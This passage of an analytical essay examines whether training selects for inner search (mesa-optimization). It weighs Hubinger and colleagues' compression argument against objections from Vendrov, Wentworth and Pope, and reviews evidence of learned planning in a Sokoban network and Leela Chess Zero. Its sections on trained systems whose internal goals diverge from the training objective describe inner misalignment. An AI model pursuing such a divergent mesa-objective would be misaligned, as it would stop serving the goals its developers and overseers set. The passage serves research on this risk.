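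Hubinger and colleagues call the human case an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Humans show that a base optimizer can produce another optimizer, but not why it happened, and a small genome is only one possible reason.

### When search is the shorter description

The compression argument works only if the search program and its objective are together shorter than the policy they replace. This is plausible for chess, where the same look-ahead search works in a vast number of positions. The argument fails for noughts and crosses, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, and for labelling random noise, which has no structure to exploit.

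The base optimizer must also be able to reach the search program. Natural selection and gradient descent both work by small changes, and a search routine may be useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues consider it unclear how strongly realistic training methods select for mesa-optimizers.

They also give a reason for search that doesn't depend on description length. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Building a system that can do $x$ bits of its own searching uses up $f(x)$ of them, and the rest goes into ready-made responses, which have to cover all $N$ situations. The total optimization behind each action is then

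$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose each bit of searching ability takes 100 bits to build. With 10 situations, using those 100 bits for ready-made responses gives 10 bits per situation, while search gives 1. With 1,000 situations, ready-made responses give 0.1 bits per situation, while search still gives 1. Search gives more when there are more than 100 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it offers a different explanation of the human case. Our ancestors may have evolved to plan because their world was varied, whether or not their genomes were short of space. The break-even point of 100 situations doesn't depend on $P$ either, so the slow rate at which evolution adds information wouldn't give search a greater advantage. If variety is the main cause, the human example applies to any AI system that developers train on sufficiently varied tasks.

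### Vendrov's objection

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov rejects the compression argument for present-day neural networks. The essay defines search as a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best. Such programs are often short, and human programmers like them because a programmer's time is usually worth more than a computer's. An extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Vendrov thinks bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow.

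Evaluating each candidate uses part of a network's fixed computation budget, which could have gone into a better direct policy. Vendrov argues that gradient descent's preference for short descriptions, if it has one, is too weak to make up for this. A trained network might therefore be a loose collection of rules of thumb.

Humans seem to be a counterexample, since evolution produced a brain that searches. Vendrov discounts this example because of the genomic bottleneck. Current networks have no equivalent, since they have far more parameters than they need. The essay adds that future training methods might have a bottleneck too, for instance if many distant computers had to train a single network over slow connections.

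Vendrov allows for other exceptions. A network might learn to search in a domain with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. It might also pursue a goal without searching, as a thermostat does when it compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. So even if the objection is right, it doesn't rule out trained networks with goals.

Vendrov's reason for setting humans aside holds only if evolution strongly favours short descriptions and this preference is why humans search. The evidence for a strong preference is thin. Maintaining DNA creates only a very weak one in small populations, and nobody has shown that the tendency for simpler variants to arise more often extends to brains. There is also no direct evidence that such a preference led to human planning.

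Vendrov's argument also assumes that gradient descent has no comparable preference. But small networks do favour simple functions, even if they don't favour weights that have a short exact description. This difference between the two preferences is a weaker reason to discount the human example than the one Vendrov gives.

### Reasons to search without a bottleneck

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replies that Vendrov's idea of search is too narrow. People planning a trip to the shops look for a free hour in the calendar, then choose a shop near wherever they will be, rather than inventing complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it.

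Efficient search needs heuristics, and Wentworth argues that a general method can generate them. One such method is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. Without its walls, a maze can be solved by walking straight to the exit, so straight-line distance helps in choosing which corridor to try first. This works for any exit, so a system can reuse such heuristics when its goal changes, and needs fewer of them.

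Wentworth also points out that large search problems contain smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might include a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same routine can find both. A system that reuses one routine has a shorter description than a system with a separate routine for each problem.

In a comment, Vendrov accepted the point about heuristics and came to think efficient search in trained networks was much more likely than he had before. But he thought that reusing a routine favours search only in recurrent networks, not in transformers, the design behind most language models. The case for excluding transformers has weakened since 2022, because transformers that write out their reasoning can solve a smaller problem in text and then use the answer.

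Vendrov still rejected the compression argument itself, at least for current methods. Part of the disagreement is over whether gradient descent favours short descriptions or only small weights. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, gave a reason for search to emerge that does not depend on compression. Ruthenis argued that animals often face situations that none of their ancestors met, where no stored response can help them. If failure is fatal, selection favours general problem-solving directly, however long its description. Wentworth agreed that the essay had missed this.

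A reader of Vendrov's essay similarly objected that Vendrov overestimated the importance of the genomic bottleneck. Search is so useful to humans, the reader argued, that it's hard to imagine an equally capable system without it. Vendrov answered that humans outdo other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge, not because individuals search especially well. The reader replied that search could be useful to many species, and that the importance of culture doesn't make search less useful.

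In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns becomes part of a lasting culture. That speed may explain why humans can do so much more than their ancestors, but it doesn't explain how an individual human comes to plan.

The reader's objection also fits the odds formula for genetic drift, in which even a small gain in fitness offsets many extra bits of description. If mutation can produce a planning circuit at all, a useful one can evolve even if its description is fairly long. Humans would then be weak evidence for the compression argument, but the lack of a bottleneck in gradient descent would also be a weak reason to expect that networks won't search.

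Some of the disagreement is only about words. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an optimizer does "some sort of search according to some objective", a definition that covers both Wentworth's shopper and bogosort. *Searching for Search*, a later essay, argues that researchers don't yet know what search is. Wentworth might consider a network that evaluates three promising plans a search process, while Vendrov might say it hardly counts as one.

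### What the genome compresses

An adult's policy depends partly on learning, but participants in the debate have so far assumed that the genome encodes a policy or a way of searching for one. Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss, among other things, how much the role of learning matters.

Alexander asks why a child whose parents punish stealing often grows up to think that stealing is wrong, instead of learning only to avoid getting caught. He also asks whether an AI system could learn the same lesson from similar training. Yudkowsky thinks it could not, because the child starts with innate machinery that the AI system lacks. Evolution searched through compact wiring algorithms, which he estimates at about 7.5 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts a much larger network directly.

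His main example is empathy. People already predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the other person's place. A small addition to this machinery could make them feel some of what they imagine, so they wince when a rock lands on somebody else's foot. Evolution could then produce cooperative behaviour by adding a few simple circuits to older ones.

This example depends more on evolution modifying what already exists than on the size of the bottleneck, to which Yudkowsky attributes the difference. Empathy required only a small change to brains that could already imagine other minds, and the change would have been just as small if the wiring instructions had filled 75 megabytes. The example is therefore better evidence that selection can change only so much at a time than that it favors short descriptions overall.

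Alexander then suggests that one can ignore evolution. Both a brain and an AI system have certain structural parameters and receive training data. If engineers copied the brain's parameters and gave the copy a human's experiences, wouldn't they get a human result? In the language of probability, the newborn would "screen off" evolution:

$$P(\text{adult} \mid \text{newborn}, \text{experience}, \text{evolution}) = P(\text{adult} \mid \text{newborn}, \text{experience})$$

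Someone who knew everything about the newborn and its later experience would learn nothing more about the adult from the history of its species.

Yudkowsky answers that the experiences of a human life aren't in the right format for gradient descent. Alexander concedes that he had confused two kinds of learning. In humans, evolution and childhood learning happen at different times and use different algorithms, while in AI a single algorithm does both.

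Alexander may have conceded too much. Yudkowsky's answer shows that gradient descent on human experiences wouldn't produce a human. But a copy of the newborn would include the brain's own learning rules, so it wouldn't use gradient descent unless the brain does. The screening-off claim holds as long as the structural parameters include everything the newborn brings to learning, such as its rewards and the timing of its development. The claim is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows what all those parameters are.

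A single algorithm probably doesn't do both jobs in AI either. Before training begins, engineers choose the network's architecture, learning rule and rewards. Pope and Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, think the genome mainly corresponds to these choices, so it is more like the code that sets up a training run than like a trained network.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It runs reflexes and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. A revised introduction to the theory, announced in 2026 in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, still says that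 the cortex largely learns from scratch.

If this is right, the pressure on length applies to the learning rules and rewards, not to everything an adult knows. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, a person could learn up to 4 gigabytes in a lifetime, 50 to 500 times the 7.5 to 75 megabytes of the genome that might encode wiring. An adult's policy can therefore have a much longer description than the genome, even if the genome is as compact as possible.

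A 2023 study of the mouse brain, cited by Asterisk, gives the theory some support. It found that a disproportionate share of cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A table of wiring rules between cell types grows with the square of the number of types, so these regions may take up much of the inherited description. But the brainstem also controls functions such as breathing, and its variety of cells doesn't show how much of the brainstem produces rewards. The finding also doesn't show that the cortex starts out as a blank learner.

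The theory also applies better to some animals than to others. A web-building spider relies mostly on innate behaviour, so compression could still act directly on its policy, even if in humans it acts mainly on the learner.

### Which process found human planning

Pope rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training because a genome differs from a trained network. Each animal has to learn from scratch, so evolution roughly tests a whole learning process, lasting billions of steps, before making one change to its design. Developers don't normally train AI systems this way. They use gradient descent, which adjusts the same network throughout training.

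What we can still learn from the analogy depends on where human planning comes from. If evolution built the machinery for planning, and learning only fills in knowledge of the world, humans would be most like AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose designers wrote a tree search and trained a network to guide it. Human planning would then be evidence about what evolution builds into a learner, not about what gradient descent finds by itself.

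If each brain learns to plan, the base optimizer that found planning is the brain's learning process, which adjusts synapses without passing the result through a genome. Humans would then be an example of a mesa-optimizer that arose without a bottleneck, and Vendrov's reason for dismissing the example would no longer apply. Byrnes's theory is closer to the AlphaZero case, since he expects brain-like AI to have a world model and a planning system by design. The evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and the truth could be a mixture.

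Gradient descent can also produce a learning process inside a network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) mentions 2023 work by von Oswald and others, who argued that transformers carry out linear regression on the examples in their input. Such a network fits a line to new data without changing its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues don't regard this as the behaviour of an agent, but it weakens the claim that AI training has nothing like evolution's two levels.

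### Short rewards and complicated goals

Hubinger and colleagues apply the compression argument to goals as well as to search. For humans to care directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed an innate model of DNA, which they could not perceive. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they are closely connected to sensory input. A preference for short descriptions could therefore explain why human goals differ from evolution's objective.

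The mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness is poor evidence for a bias towards short programs, because several other explanations also predict it. A child that cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an innate dislike of pain avoids this computation, so a penalty on running time favours it too. Yudkowsky notes that early humans lacked the knowledge to make such calculations, and that mutation can more easily produce a dislike of rotten food. Asterisk adds that rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything.

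A small genome also doesn't imply that adults have simple goals. Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, even though the genome can't contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that some circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, link learned concepts to innate signals by learning to predict how the steering subsystem is about to react. Laughter might begin as a reaction to mild danger in a safe setting, such as tickling, and later become attached to jokes.

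According to Asterisk, Byrnes's proposals still lack full biological detail. But if they are roughly right, a short set of rewards can lead to goals that take a very long description, because the concepts in those goals come from experience. The genomic bottleneck would then limit the rewards but only loosely constrain the goals.

The comparison with AI is weaker still. Hubinger and colleagues note that describing the base objective takes the most space when a system's input contains little information about it, and that machine learning seems to differ from evolution in this respect. Early humans had no way to find out about DNA, but a language model can read about its own training objective. The model might then store a short pointer to that information instead of a long description. This removes one reason for a trained model's goals to differ from the objective, though they could still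 differ for other reasons.

### Search inside trained networks

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found planning inside networks that were not built from anything like a genome.

The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. They found that it stores its plans in "path channels". Each channel is a map of the board, and a high value at a square means a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction.

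The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test this account, the researchers erased the information the channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing it in the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, because erasing the information in a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

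Gradient descent can therefore find a planning algorithm without a genomic bottleneck. But Vendrov expected search in tasks like Sokoban, where the levels vary and offer few shortcuts. The network's convolutional architecture is also a form of compression, since it lets one rule for extending a path work across the whole board. To separate the effect of compression from the usefulness of planning, researchers would have to vary the pressure on description length while keeping the task the same, which this study didn't do.

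Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They treat the values in the path channels as both the plan and a rough measure of its worth. This measure differs slightly from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because the channels don't record the length of a path. The network tends to choose short paths only because they usually join up first. It might not count as an optimizer under a definition that requires a separate, explicit objective. The researchers consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

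Transformers can learn to search as well. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with $k$ layers that can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps in a network of linked points. Nine layers give 65 steps, more than the 60 turns in the maze example, and each further layer nearly doubles the distance. A fixed number of layers is therefore less of an obstacle to looking ahead than it might seem. The paper proves that gradient-based training can reach this design, but only with suitably chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning. It doesn't show that a model would discover the method from ordinary text.

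A chess network gives a better idea of how search and heuristics combine. Leela Chess Zero normally uses a tree search, but its 15-layer transformer can also choose moves in a single pass. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that this transformer represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one, although Vendrov had guessed in 2022 that AlphaZero's similar network didn't search when used alone. Leela's developers train the transformer to predict the moves that the tree search favours, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating a system that already did.

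Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then looked for puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final answer. They found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected by similar rules. The network's look-ahead still worked in the failed puzzles, but later layers overrode the result, usually replacing a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quieter one. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

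According to the compression argument, search is attractive because it replaces a long list of responses. Leela's network has learned to look ahead, but it has also kept many heuristics, and in thousands of positions the heuristics determine the move.
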